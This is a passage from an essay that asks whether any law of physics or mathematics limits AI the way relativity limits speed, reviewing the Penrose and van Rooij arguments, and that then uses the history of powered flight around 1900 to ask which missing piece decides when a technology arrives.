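Whether every faster-than-light design needs negative energy is still open. Ken Olum proved in 1998 that faster-than-light travel requires it, given a particular definition of such travel and a technical assumption about how matter and gravity affect light rays. Barak Shoshany and Ben Snodgrass argue that this assumption fails for a wide class of warp drives, including Alcubierre's. Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser reached a conclusion similar to Olum's for a broad family of warp bubbles, but only for those they considered "physically reasonable". Greg Huey has proposed a faster-than-light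 drive made of thin membranes that satisfies the weak energy condition and falls outside the assumptions of Santiago and colleagues.

Le points out that passing every energy test wouldn't show that suitable matter exists, that it would behave stably over time, or that the drive would be free of causal paradoxes. Alcubierre's own bubble contains no route into the past, but he expected that a similar idea could produce one, and in 1996 Allen Everett showed how to do it with two bubbles. *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (2023) treats warp drives mainly as a tool for studying such violations of causality, not as a realistic way to travel in the near future.

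Physics therefore forbids anything from moving through space faster than light. Nobody has proved a warp drive impossible, but it would need a kind of matter that nobody has seen in anything like the necessary amount, and it too might allow messages to be sent into the past.

### Who compares AI with faster-than-light travel

The comparison with faster-than-light travel appears mostly in informal writing, and some writers make it to stress a difference. Rao used it to dismiss AGI, whereas Wolfram set AI apart from something he guessed was impossible. In *What first*, a thread on the AnandTech computer forum about which of the two would come sooner, one poster thought that faster-than-light travel was impossible because of the energy it would take, but that AI was "more or less inevitable". None of them names a law that AI would have to break.

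Some scholars claim to have found a law that limits AI, using arguments from mathematics, where limits can be as strict as any in physics. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts such arguments by what the sceptic claims is impossible. A sceptic may hold that no computer could ever do what people do, that a computer could do it but only in an absurd amount of time, or that a computer could do it quickly but could never learn how from a realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of sceptical arguments amount to the claim about learning.

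### Penrose's claim that insight is not computable

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in books of 1989 and 1994 that mathematicians can see truths that no computer could establish. The philosopher John Lucas had made a similar argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), which concludes that "minds cannot be explained as machines". Both arguments rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any set of formal rules $F$ strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence $G(F)$ that amounts to "the rules $F$ do not prove this sentence". If $F$ is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then $G(F)$ is true and $F$ can't prove it. A computer that prints out theorems is equivalent to such a set of rules, so the theorem applies to it too.

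Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* reproduces Penrose's version. Suppose some rules $F$ capture all my mathematical reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so $F$ is sound, and so is $F'$, which is $F$ plus the assumption that I am $F$. I therefore know $G(F')$ is true. By Gödel's theorem, $F'$ can't prove it. But $F'$ was supposed to include everything I can know on that assumption, so I can't be $F$, whatever rules $F$ contains.

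Critics mostly reject the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound". Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from logical axioms that seemed evident, until Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Without knowing that my reasoning is sound, I know only that *if* it is sound, then $G(F')$ is true. A computer can prove such a conditional too, so the argument no longer separates people from machines.

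Many logicians consider the matter closed, and *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". But people still defend the argument. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites Lucas and Penrose among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer.

If Penrose is right that people have an ability no computation can reproduce, something in the physics of the brain must be beyond computation. No established theory describes such a process, though Penrose thinks a future extension of quantum physics will. The supposed barrier to AI therefore depends on an undiscovered law, whereas the barrier to faster-than-light travel depends on relativity, which physicists have tested for more than a century. Penrose's barrier would also stop only ordinary computers, since a machine built to use the new physics might do whatever the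 brain does.

A related result is rigorous but narrower. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider an AI that checks whether computer programs always finish running. It may answer or say that it doesn't know. They call it accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. They then construct a program that does the following:

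1. It takes as input another program and a record of the AI's work on that program.
2. If the record shows that the AI certified the other program as always finishing, it runs that program and then gives a different output.
3. Otherwise it stops at once.

If the AI is accurate, this program always finishes, because it runs only programs that finish. But the AI can never certify that it does. If the AI certified it, someone could run the program on itself and the record of that certification, and the program's output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. The users, who assume the AI is accurate, can therefore prove that the program always finishes, but the AI can't.

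The users' advantage comes from their trust, not from any special human insight. Another AI that assumed the first one was accurate could write out the same short proof. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim to separate all AI from human reasoning, and their definition of accuracy is so strict that a single wrong answer would violate it. No mathematician or current language model meets that standard.

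The AI proofs of 2026 don't refute Penrose. In one of them, from October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Because a Lean proof is derived from fixed formal rules, it doesn't contradict Penrose's claim, which is about truths that lie outside whatever rules a machine follows. But the result does show that a computer can prove something specialists had been unable to prove for 35 years. If people have an ability that goes beyond computation, research mathematics seems to need less of it than Penrose's readers might have expected.

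### The claim that learning to be human-like is intractable

In a newer argument, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that the mind is a kind of computation but say that engineers still can't reproduce it in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and they claim a formal proof that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable.

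Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size $n$. At size 100, a problem that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, too many for any computer to carry out.

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data are perfect records of situations and of what people did in them, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is a rule giving the probability of each pair. She may use any method of learning, now known or still to come. She has to find a program $A$, below some maximum size, that meets a very low standard:

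$$\Pr\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $B_s$ is the set of things a person might do in it, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $n$ measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the score random guessing would get, and $\epsilon(n)$ is a small margin above it. So Dr. Ingenia's program only has to be slightly more human-like than random guessing, and her method only has to succeed some of the time.

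The proof links her task to a puzzle known as Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of inputs paired with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable, although his result, like most of its kind, depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about which problems are hard. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could use it to solve Hirahara's puzzle. They would give it the puzzle's samples as records of human behaviour, then tell which case was true by checking whether the resulting program beat chance on fresh samples. Since the puzzle has no fast solution under that assumption, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist either.

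They conclude that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to match people in exponentially many situations. They say current systems appear successful because people haven't tested them rigorously enough.

The disputed step is giving the puzzle's samples to Dr. Ingenia's method. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning there. In the task description, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can generate. A method could work well on human behaviour, which is full of structure, but fail on Hirahara's puzzles, and the proof would then reach no contradiction. The proof does establish that no method learns every possible pattern efficiently, which computer scientists have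 known since the 1980s.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to tasks other than learning human behaviour. The mathematics would be the same if Dr. Ingenia were learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, yet neural networks learned to do that in 2012. A defender could answer that ImageNet has a fixed size, while the theorem is about what happens as problems grow. But Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would make it intractable to learn to sort dark pictures from bright ones, which is easy at any size.

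Guerzhoy also writes that to repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Pointing to a part of human behaviour that no one could learn from examples, such as messages a person encrypts with a secret key, would not help much, because failing to predict them has little to do with intelligence. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that learned ImageNet had a design suited to images, and the right design for human behaviour might exist as well, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it does. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his reply in 2026.

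In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced people who use language, and if producing such creatures were intractable, then either the usual assumption about hard problems is false or something fantastically unlikely happened here. This argument is weaker than his objection to the proof. Our existence can't rule out the fantastically unlikely event, because we could only observe a world in which we had evolved (an observation selection effect). Evolving a brain is also a different task from learning human behaviour from records.

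The AI proofs of 2026 bear more directly on this claim than on Penrose's. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their result to problem-solving and reasoning as well as to the whole mind, and say that performance "cannot scale up". But the standard in their theorem is how closely a system resembles people. A system that proves a conjecture no person could prove is not behaving much like a person, so it could fail their test while doing better than people at the task. Insufficiently rigorous testing can't explain a computer-checked proof either, because the check doesn't depend on a tester who could be fooled. Even a repaired theorem might therefore show only that machine learning can't copy people, not that it can't match or surpass them at intellectual work.

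The paper has a stronger case against claims that AGI is inevitable. It argues that anyone who makes them should be able to describe a feasible way to reach AGI, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved inevitability.

### Laws that do limit AI

Some laws certainly apply to AI. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. No AI will ever do that, but there is no evidence that people can either. Many other problems appear to need an amount of computing that grows exponentially with their size, and some writers infer that these limits will keep AI from getting far ahead of people. The essayist Gwern replies that this ignores extra computing resources and how a small advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in results. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters even though neither can search every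 line of play.

Physics limits computers too. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. A conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. As with the speed of light, no engineering can get that kind of computer past this limit. But the limit is on computation per unit of energy, so a machine with 50 million times the power, about a gigawatt, has a ceiling 50 million times as high, whereas no amount of energy gets a craft past $c$.

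No known law limits AI the way relativity limits speed. Brains obey the laws of physics, so unless Penrose is right about undiscovered physics, a law could at most rule out human-level intelligence in some kind of machine or by some way of training it. To put AI in the same category as faster-than-light travel, someone would have to name an intellectual task that people can do and prove that no computer could do it, or that none could learn it with feasible time and data. Penrose tried to prove the first and van Rooij and colleagues the second, but neither attempt succeeded.

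## Find the missing piece: flight around 1900

Birds had shown that flight was physically possible, so the open question in 1900 was what people still lacked. The common answer is a light enough engine.

*Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901) divides the problem of flight into three parts: building wings that can hold a machine up, supplying the power to drive it, and balancing and steering it in the air. Wilbur Wright presented the paper to the Western Society of Engineers two years before he and his brother Orville made their first powered flight. He said the first two difficulties were "to a certain extent solved", and that once someone had worked out balance and steering, the age of flying machines would have arrived.

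Wilbur was right that control was the largest gap, but he underrated the other two. Within months the brothers stopped trusting the published data on lift, and a year later they found that nobody could tell them how to design a propeller.

### Engines

Octave Chanute, a railway engineer who had built gliders, gave some figures on engines when he introduced Wilbur's lecture. They are in pounds per horsepower, the inverse of the power-to-weight ratio, so lower is better. The first four rows below are his, and the last two are the Wrights'.

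| Engine | Date | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotive | about 1886 | 200 |
| Lightest steam engine, used in ships | about 1886 | 60 |
| Lightest steam engine | 1901 | 10 |
| Gas engines | 1901 | 12½ to 15 |
| What the Wrights asked manufacturers for | 1902 | 25 |
| The Wrights' own engine | 1903 | about 17 |

In 1886 the lightest kind of 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, almost as much as the Wrights' whole aeroplane with its pilot. Chanute said engineers who looked into flight soon decided that the great obstacle was the lack of a light motor. The inventor Hiram Maxim had reached the same conclusion. In *Artificial and Natural Flight* (Maxim, 1908), he recalled that when he tried to design a helicopter in the early 1870s, "the engine was always too heavy".

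By 1901 that was no longer true. The Wrights wanted an 8-horsepower engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, and Wilbur knew of several builders who had made motors at about 9 pounds per horsepower. Most manufacturers they asked said they were too busy. Orville's account, reprinted in Wright and Wright, *The Early History of the Airplane*, mentions one firm that offered a 135-pound motor rated at 8 horsepower, but the brothers doubted the rating. They built their own with their mechanic, Charles Taylor, and had it running on a test block in six weeks.

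The Wright brothers' engine gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds, then dropped to 12 within a minute. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says it weighed about 200 pounds with all its equipment. So the engine that first flew was heavier for its power than the ones Chanute had described two years earlier. Orville later judged that a motor of that size should have given more than twice as much power.

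### Two machines with power to spare

Maxim, an American in London who had made a fortune from the machine gun, built a far more powerful flying machine than the Wrights did. It had 4,000 square feet of wing, carried three men and weighed just under 8,000 pounds. Its two steam engines delivered about 363 horsepower to the propellers. He ran it along a railway track with wooden guard rails above the wheels, which let it rise a little but kept it from flying away.

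On its last run the machine lifted clear of the lower rails after about 600 feet and pressed up against the guard rails. At 900 feet an axle gave way under the upward pull, and soon after, a wheel tore up about 100 feet of the guard rail. Maxim shut off the steam, and the machine sank into the turf. The wheels had left no tracks beside where they landed, so he concluded that the machine had been fully airborne. He estimated the total lift at 10,000 pounds or more.

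Sources disagree about the year of the crash. One transcript of Wilbur's 1901 lecture gives 1884, but that must be a slip, because he says in the same passage that nearly eight years had passed. A later version gives 1893. NASA gives 1894, which fits Maxim's note that he wrote his account that autumn.

Wilbur said that Maxim's machine had failed because nobody could balance or steer it. In Maxim's slightly different account, the guard rails were there to stop the machine from flying, and he shut off the steam because a rail had broken. He planned to steer by running one propeller faster than the other and expected the angle of the wings to correct any roll, but he never tested either in free flight. The run is therefore strong evidence that he had enough power and lift for a short flight, but it doesn't show that he could have controlled one. He gave up after spending $100,000.

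Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a better record. In 1896 his unmanned steam-powered model, weighing 30 pounds, made two long flights over the Potomac River. He then built a full-sized version with a 52-horsepower engine, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights'. The aircraft failed on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew.

NASA's historians blame Langley for spending too much effort on the engine and too little on structure and control. He also assumed that results from small models would carry over directly to a full-sized aircraft. The aircraft fell into the river as it left its launching platform, before its pilot could steer, so his failure isn't a clean test of how much control mattered. But it does show that a large surplus of power couldn't make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

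### The lift equation and its bad number

Designers in 1900 calculated lift with a formula that NASA sets out as

$$L = k\,V^2 A\,c_l$$

where $L$ is the lift in pounds, $V$ is the speed of the air over the wing in miles per hour, and $A$ is the wing area in square feet. The Smeaton coefficient, $k$, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air squarely at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, $c_l$, is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on such a plate of the same area. It depends on the shape of the wing and on the angle at which it meets the air.

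The Wrights took $k$ as .005 and used lift coefficients that the glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had measured. For a wing at an angle of three degrees, Lilienthal's coefficient was 0.545. Their 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing, so in a 21-mile wind the formula gives

$$0.005\times 21^2\times 165\times 0.545\approx 198\ \text{pounds}$$

This was just enough for a 52-pound glider and a 145-pound pilot. When they flew it as a kite with a man on board, it needed a wind of about 25 miles per hour and an angle closer to 20 degrees than to three.

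For 1901 the Wright brothers nearly doubled the wing area to 308 square feet and copied the curvature that Lilienthal had used for his tables. The formula now predicted 243 pounds of lift in a 17-mile-per-hour wind, enough to carry the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240 pounds. In practice that wind couldn't hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur put the lift at "scarcely one-third of the calculated amount".

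He suspected several errors. The instrument that measured the wind seemed to read nearly 15 percent too high, the Smeaton coefficient was too large, and Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50 percent above what the brothers' own first tests suggested. The brothers eventually settled on a Smeaton coefficient of .0033. Putting the corrections into the formula one after another gives the following.

| Correction | Lift the formula predicts for the 1901 glider |
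|---|---|
| None | 243 pounds |
| Smeaton coefficient reduced to .0033 | 160 pounds |
| Wind speed also corrected | 121 pounds |
| Lift coefficient also corrected | 81 pounds |

The last figure is a third of the first, which matches what Wilbur saw. People usually attribute most of the error to the Smeaton coefficient, but correcting it alone would have left the prediction at about double the actual value.

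The modern value of the coefficient is .00326. NASA notes that published values ran from .0027 to .005, so the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission goes too far in describing the old value as unquestioned for almost 150 years. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, mentions that Albert Wells of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had correctly measured the force on a flat plate in the 1890s, using an air-conditioning duct. Designers still used the old figure despite the better data.

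In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio. Inside it, a balance compared the lift of a small model wing with the force on a flat plate in the same airflow. They could then find the lift coefficient without knowing the Smeaton coefficient or the exact wind speed, because an error in either would affect both forces equally.

They tried about 200 shapes quickly, then measured nearly 50 of them at every 2½ degrees from zero to 45, for some 900 readings. The readings seemed to show more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which looked absurd and contradicted everyone who had measured it before. If that was right, a weathervane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other should not point into the wind, because any small turn would increase the pressure on the plate that was pushing it further round. They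 built the vane, and it behaved as predicted.

The tests also changed the Wrights' view of Lilienthal. His coefficients were right for his own short wings with their curved outline, but the Wrights' wings were long, narrow and rectangular. The brothers used the new data to design a 1902 glider whose lift was about seven times its drag, up from five for the previous glider, according to Kochersberger in *Reflections on the Wright Experience*.

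### How much power the Flyer needed

The same formula shows how little the Wrights had to spare in 1903. According to *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications*, the aeroplane weighed 605 pounds and had 510 square feet of wing. A 145-pound pilot brought the total to 750 pounds. Orville's telegram to his father gave the speed through the air as 31 miles per hour, so the wing needed a lift coefficient of

$$c_l=\frac{750}{0.0033\times 31^2\times 510}\approx 0.46$$

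A designer who still believed in .005 would have thought 337 square feet of wing was enough, but an aeroplane that small would have had to fly at about 38 miles per hour to stay up.

For the drag we can use the thrust, since the two are equal in steady level flight. *1903 Engine* gives the thrust as 90 pounds. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second, and 31 miles per hour is about 45.5 feet per second. The propellers turned 66 percent of the power they received into useful work, and the chains that drove them lost about 5 percent on the way. The engine therefore had to supply

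$$P=\frac{90\times 45.5}{550\times 0.66\times 0.95}\approx 11.9\ \text{horsepower}$$

It gave 12 to 12½ once it had warmed up, so the margin was between 1 and 5 percent.

This estimate assumes 90 pounds of drag, the most the aeroplane could have had without slowing down, so the margin was wider if the drag was lower. If the Flyer had only matched the 1902 glider's ratio of lift to drag, its drag would have been 107 pounds and it would have needed 14 horsepower, more than the engine could sustain. Its ratio was probably better because it flew so low. Kochersberger, who worked on a replica in 2003, reports that closeness to the ground and the downward droop of the wings add a great deal of lift.

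With so little to spare, a mistake in any part of the design would have looked like a shortage of power. At the same drag, the smaller wing suggested by the old Smeaton coefficient would have needed 14.6 horsepower because it had to fly faster. Chanute visited the brothers' camp at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, that autumn and told them that designers usually allowed 20 percent for losses in transmission, which would have raised the requirement to about 14 horsepower. Alarmed, the brothers hung a chain over a sprocket with bags of sand on each side, measured how much extra weight it took to move it, and again found a loss of 5 percent.

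The Wright brothers had expected the propellers to be easy, and planned to borrow the theory from marine engineers. But after a century of building ships' propellers, marine engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers argued for months before they worked out how to treat a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral. Their propellers were about a third more efficient than Maxim's or Langley's. With propellers like those, the Flyer would have needed nearly 16 horsepower, which its engine could produce only for the first few seconds.

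The Flyer carried about 62 pounds per horsepower, and Maxim's machine about 22. The Wrights needed less power per pound because they had better wings and propellers, so the power-to-weight ratio required for flight depended on the design. A designer with poor wings or propellers had to wait for a better engine. Maxim estimated that a 12-pound goose flies on a twelfth of a horsepower, or 144 pounds per horsepower.

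### Control

Lilienthal balanced his gliders by swinging his body. *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908) explains why the brothers thought this could never work for a large machine. The pilot's weight and the distance he can move it are limited, but the force of a gust grows with the size of the wings and the speed of the wind.

They wanted a method that drew its force from the wind. Wilbur had noticed that buzzards recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers' version, wing warping, used wires to twist the whole wing so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The steeper end lifted more and the other less, which rolled the machine. Since the correcting force came from the same air as the disturbance, the two would grow together. Wilbur tried this in 1899 on a kite five feet across.

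The Wrights controlled pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, with a small movable surface in front of the wings. This unexpectedly made the glider safer when it lost headway. Lilienthal's gliders tended to dive into the ground when that happened, but the Wrights' 1901 glider lost headway twice and settled flat onto the sand both times.

They had more trouble with turning. When they warped the wings of the 1901 glider to raise one side, that side rose, then fell back, and the machine swung the wrong way. The wing with more lift also had more drag, which slowed it down until it lost the extra lift. Engineers now call this adverse yaw. A pilot who flew in straight lines, as Lilienthal mostly did, was unlikely to notice it.

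In 1902 the brothers added a fixed vertical tail, which in some conditions made the glider more dangerous. As the pilot came out of a turn, the lower wing could slow and drop until its tip dug into the sand. Orville suggested making the tail movable, and Wilbur proposed connecting it to the warping control so the pilot could work both with one movement. This gave them control over roll, pitch and yaw, the left-and-right swing of the nose. They applied for a patent on the glider's control system before they had flown with an engine.

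They also had to learn to use it. Wilbur calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, over some 2,000 glides of about nine seconds each. He said nobody would think it safe to ride a bicycle through a crowded city street after so little practice. The brothers first hoped to practise for hours by tethering their glider in a steady wind, but it lifted so poorly that they got only about two minutes of practice in 1900. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides.

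Most other designers were trying to build a machine that would right itself. The Wrights rejected this because the same forces that restored balance in calm air upset it in wind. They aimed for a machine that gusts would not disturb, with a pilot to keep it balanced. Culick finds no evidence that they meant the Flyer to be unstable, but it was. By his calculation, an error in its pitch doubled in about 0.6 seconds if the pilot did nothing. He describes this as slightly longer than a person's reaction time, so a practised pilot could control the machine.

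The Wright brothers hadn't fully solved the control problem by December 1903 either. Their longest flight that month lasted 59 seconds, in a roughly straight line. In 1904 they found that their new machine would sometimes tip over sideways while circling, whatever the pilot did. They didn't solve that until September 1905. On 4 October they flew 20 miles in 33 minutes.

### The theory came later

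Cayley sketched the operational principle of the aeroplane in 1799, a century before the Wrights began, but the circulation theory of lift was developed only as they were finishing. Martin Kutta in Germany published an early version in 1902, Nikolai Joukowski in Russia gave the general result in 1906, and Lanchester's book followed in 1907. Part of the theory came from practice, since Kutta's first paper drew on Lilienthal's observation that air should leave the rear edge of a good wing smoothly.

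The Wrights used none of it. In 1908, more than four years after people began flying aeroplanes, Maxim wrote that the few mathematicians who had done experiments found the actual lift of a wing "unaccountable". He also reported Chanute's view that a wing lifts 20 times as much as Newton's formula allows.

The theory of stability was just as late. George Bryan and W. E. Williams published the first correct analysis in 1904, too late to influence the Wrights' design, though it would have helped them. When the nose of their 1904 machine kept rising and falling, the brothers moved the engine backwards, which made the problem worse. They found by trial that they needed weight at the front, and sometimes carried as much as 70 pounds of ballast there. The simple argument for why this works dates from the 1930s.

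The Wrights couldn't do without measurement. They used their tables to work out how big to make the wings, though the tables didn't explain why a curved surface lifts. The propeller was a partial exception, since they had no time for a long series of trials and had to reason out how it worked before they could design one.

### Whether power or control came last

There is a good case that engines decided roughly when people would fly. Without a light engine, perfect control would only have produced better gliders. Maxim thought the successful aeroplanes of 1908 followed his own plan, and that the main change was getting rid of the boiler, water tank and steam engine. He had an interest in saying so, but he was right about the weight of steam equipment. His machine carried 600 pounds of water for runs of about a thousand feet, so its power in 1894 doesn't prove that anyone could have made a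 long flight that year.

Better engines may also have helped prompt the work on control. Gliding needs no engine, and one of Cayley's gliders carried his coachman across a small valley in 1853. Yet serious practice in the air began only with Lilienthal in 1891. The Wrights described 1885 to 1900 as a time of unusual activity in aeronautics, and Chanute saw engines become much lighter over almost exactly the same years. Better engines probably made flight look worth the effort, though no account from the people involved proves it.

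The control idea wasn't unique to the Wrights. John Montgomery experimented with wing warping in California in the 1890s, and Edson Gallaudet, a physics instructor at Yale, flew wing-warping kites before the Wrights did. Culick thinks someone else would have invented the aeroplane if the Wrights hadn't. By 1908 Maxim could print photographs of French aeroplanes in flight, but the French aeroplanes don't independently test Culick's claim, because Ferdinand Ferber, who encouraged the pioneers in Paris, had been in touch with the Wrights.

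The argument that control was the missing piece is that power was no longer scarce when the Wrights flew. Their engine was mediocre by the standards of 1901, and Langley's was four times as powerful. About nine years passed between Maxim's run and the first flight, and during that time designers mainly lacked good wing data, an efficient propeller and a way to control the machine. The Wrights supplied all three in about four years, so the delay could have been shorter if more people had worked on the right problem.

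So the missing piece in 1880 was the engine, and by 1895 it was control and data. None of these was an unknown principle. But the Wright brothers recalled that the failures of the 1890s had so discouraged the public that it classed believers in flight "with the inventors of perpetual motion". Shortly before the brothers found the missing method, people had mistaken its absence for a physical impossibility.

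Anyone who uses flight to argue that AI lacks only compute has to allow for those nine years. Maxim's machine also suggests a way to check such a claim. If only one quantity is missing, a machine with plenty of it should work. If that machine doesn't work, something else is missing too, and the way it fails may show what. The details of the failure matter, because a machine that breaks at launch, as Langley's did, doesn't show whether anyone could have steered it.

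## Ask how well experts could tell at the time

We can now see that flight in 1901 lacked good data, an efficient propeller and a method of control. At the time, some good scientists decided that it needed a discovery nobody had made. Physicists in the 1930s had a harder problem, because nuclear power did depend on a fact nobody had yet discovered.

### Newcomb's argument from size

Simon Newcomb, the astronomer Clarke used as an example of a failure of nerve, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. He accepted that physicists might one day learn what causes gravity and how to control it, and that people could then cross continents at the speed of planets. Nobody could know whether that would happen, so he asked what inventors could do without such a discovery.

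Newcomb's answer rested on the effect of size. If one flying machine has the same shape as another but is twice as long, wide and thick, it has eight times the volume, and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area. Its engine gives more than four times the power but less than eight. Thinner parts would be lighter but weaker. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would succeed first. He pointed out that most flying animals are insects and that the largest flier, the condor, reportedly struggles to take off after a big meal. He predicted that the first successful machine would be a watchmaker's work and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying a man, he argued, would require "some new metal or some new force".

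The geometry is correct. Wright and Wright recall that as boys they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse.

Newcomb went wrong in treating the extra load on each square foot of wing as a barrier. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing with twice the load per square foot only has to move about 41 percent faster. If the shape stays the same, the drag is a fixed fraction of the weight, and the power needed is the drag times the speed. For a machine enlarged $s$ times in every dimension,

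$$V\propto\sqrt{s},\qquad P\propto s^{3}\times\sqrt{s}=s^{3.5}$$

Each doubling of size therefore takes about 11 times the power from an engine eight times as heavy, which is a modest penalty of 41 percent more power per pound.

Maxim's figure of 144 pounds per horsepower for a 12-pound goose shows how modest the effect of size was. A goose enlarged to the Flyer's 750 pounds would be about four times as long and would need about twice the power per pound, or one horsepower for every 72 pounds. That comes to a little over 10 horsepower, and the Flyer flew on about 12. Newcomb showed that size made flight harder but never calculated how much harder.

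Newcomb's new metal would also have been less useful than he thought. He wanted a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton, or about half a pound per square foot. The glider the Wrights tested that same summer weighed about a third of a pound per square foot and carried a man. They got the stiffness by bracing two wings against each other with struts and wire. Newcomb's sheet would have been much harder to brace, but it had eight times the wing area the Flyer needed.

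Measurements already in print showed that larger animals can fly with less wing area for their weight. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* (1869) reported a French study that found a crane weighs 339 times as much as a sparrow and has a seventh of the wing area for its weight. The cube root of 339 is almost exactly seven, so the two birds follow Newcomb's law closely, and both fly. The magazine nonetheless concluded, much as Newcomb did 32 years later, that people would not fly until someone discovered a stronger and lighter material, but the Wrights flew with wood, cloth and wire.

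### The sentence people quote

Newcomb's best-known remark on flight is that "no possible combination of known substances" and known kinds of machinery and force could make a practical flying machine. He considered this demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be. The remark comes from the last essay in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), not from the 1901 article, and the book was published more than two years after the Wrights first flew. He writes in the preface that most of the essay came from *The Independent*, where he had written about flight in October 1903, and some from *McClure's*.

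Newcomb's revisions made his text more doubtful about flight, which was the wrong direction. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* preserves some of the 1903 wording, where he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird. By 1906 he called this only "not impossible". In 1903 he also compared flight with squaring the circle, but added that past experience did not make this conclusion necessary. The 1906 book leaves out that caution. He may have written the famous sentence in either year.

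The later essay has better arguments than the earlier one. Newcomb noted that a bird is a complete machine, while an aeroplane has to carry a pilot as dead weight, so "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". That is a fair limit on what an existence proof shows. He also accepted that speed can make up for a small wing, and that a wing ten feet square would need to fly at no more than a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. His new objection was that nobody could land safely at that speed, but the Flyer had five times that wing area and flew at about 45 feet per second.

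Newcomb conceded another point to Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, who had observed that a designer could avoid the law of size by combining many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed that his law applied only to machines of the same shape. Designers could change the shape, so the law could not show that no combination of known parts would work.

Newcomb's reputation made the evidence harder to see. *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* (Kelly, *Harper's Magazine*, 1955) argued that few people read Newcomb's 1903 article but editors did, and that editors who were sure flight was impossible would not print reports of it. In 1904 and 1905 the Wrights flew over a cow pasture beside a public road and an electric railway. Passengers came to the office of the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why it had printed nothing. Its city editor later told Kelly, "We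 just didn't believe it."

### Other forecasts of flight

The geologist Joseph Le Conte argued in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888 that human flight was impossible. He reasoned that no flying animal weighs more than about 50 pounds, that no engine will ever do better than an animal's body, and that a machine with its fuel and operator must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. His conclusion follows if all three premises are true.

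His second premise was already doubtful. At an 1868 exhibition in London, John Stringfellow had shown a steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler but without water or fuel, and *Scientific American* calculated its power at slightly over one horsepower. Maxim's estimate for the goose implies that its flight muscle would weigh 14 pounds per horsepower even if it made up only a tenth of the bird. Le Conte's first premise failed later, when palaeontologists found pterosaurs that probably weighed several hundred pounds, so the largest living flier was a poor guide to the largest possible one.

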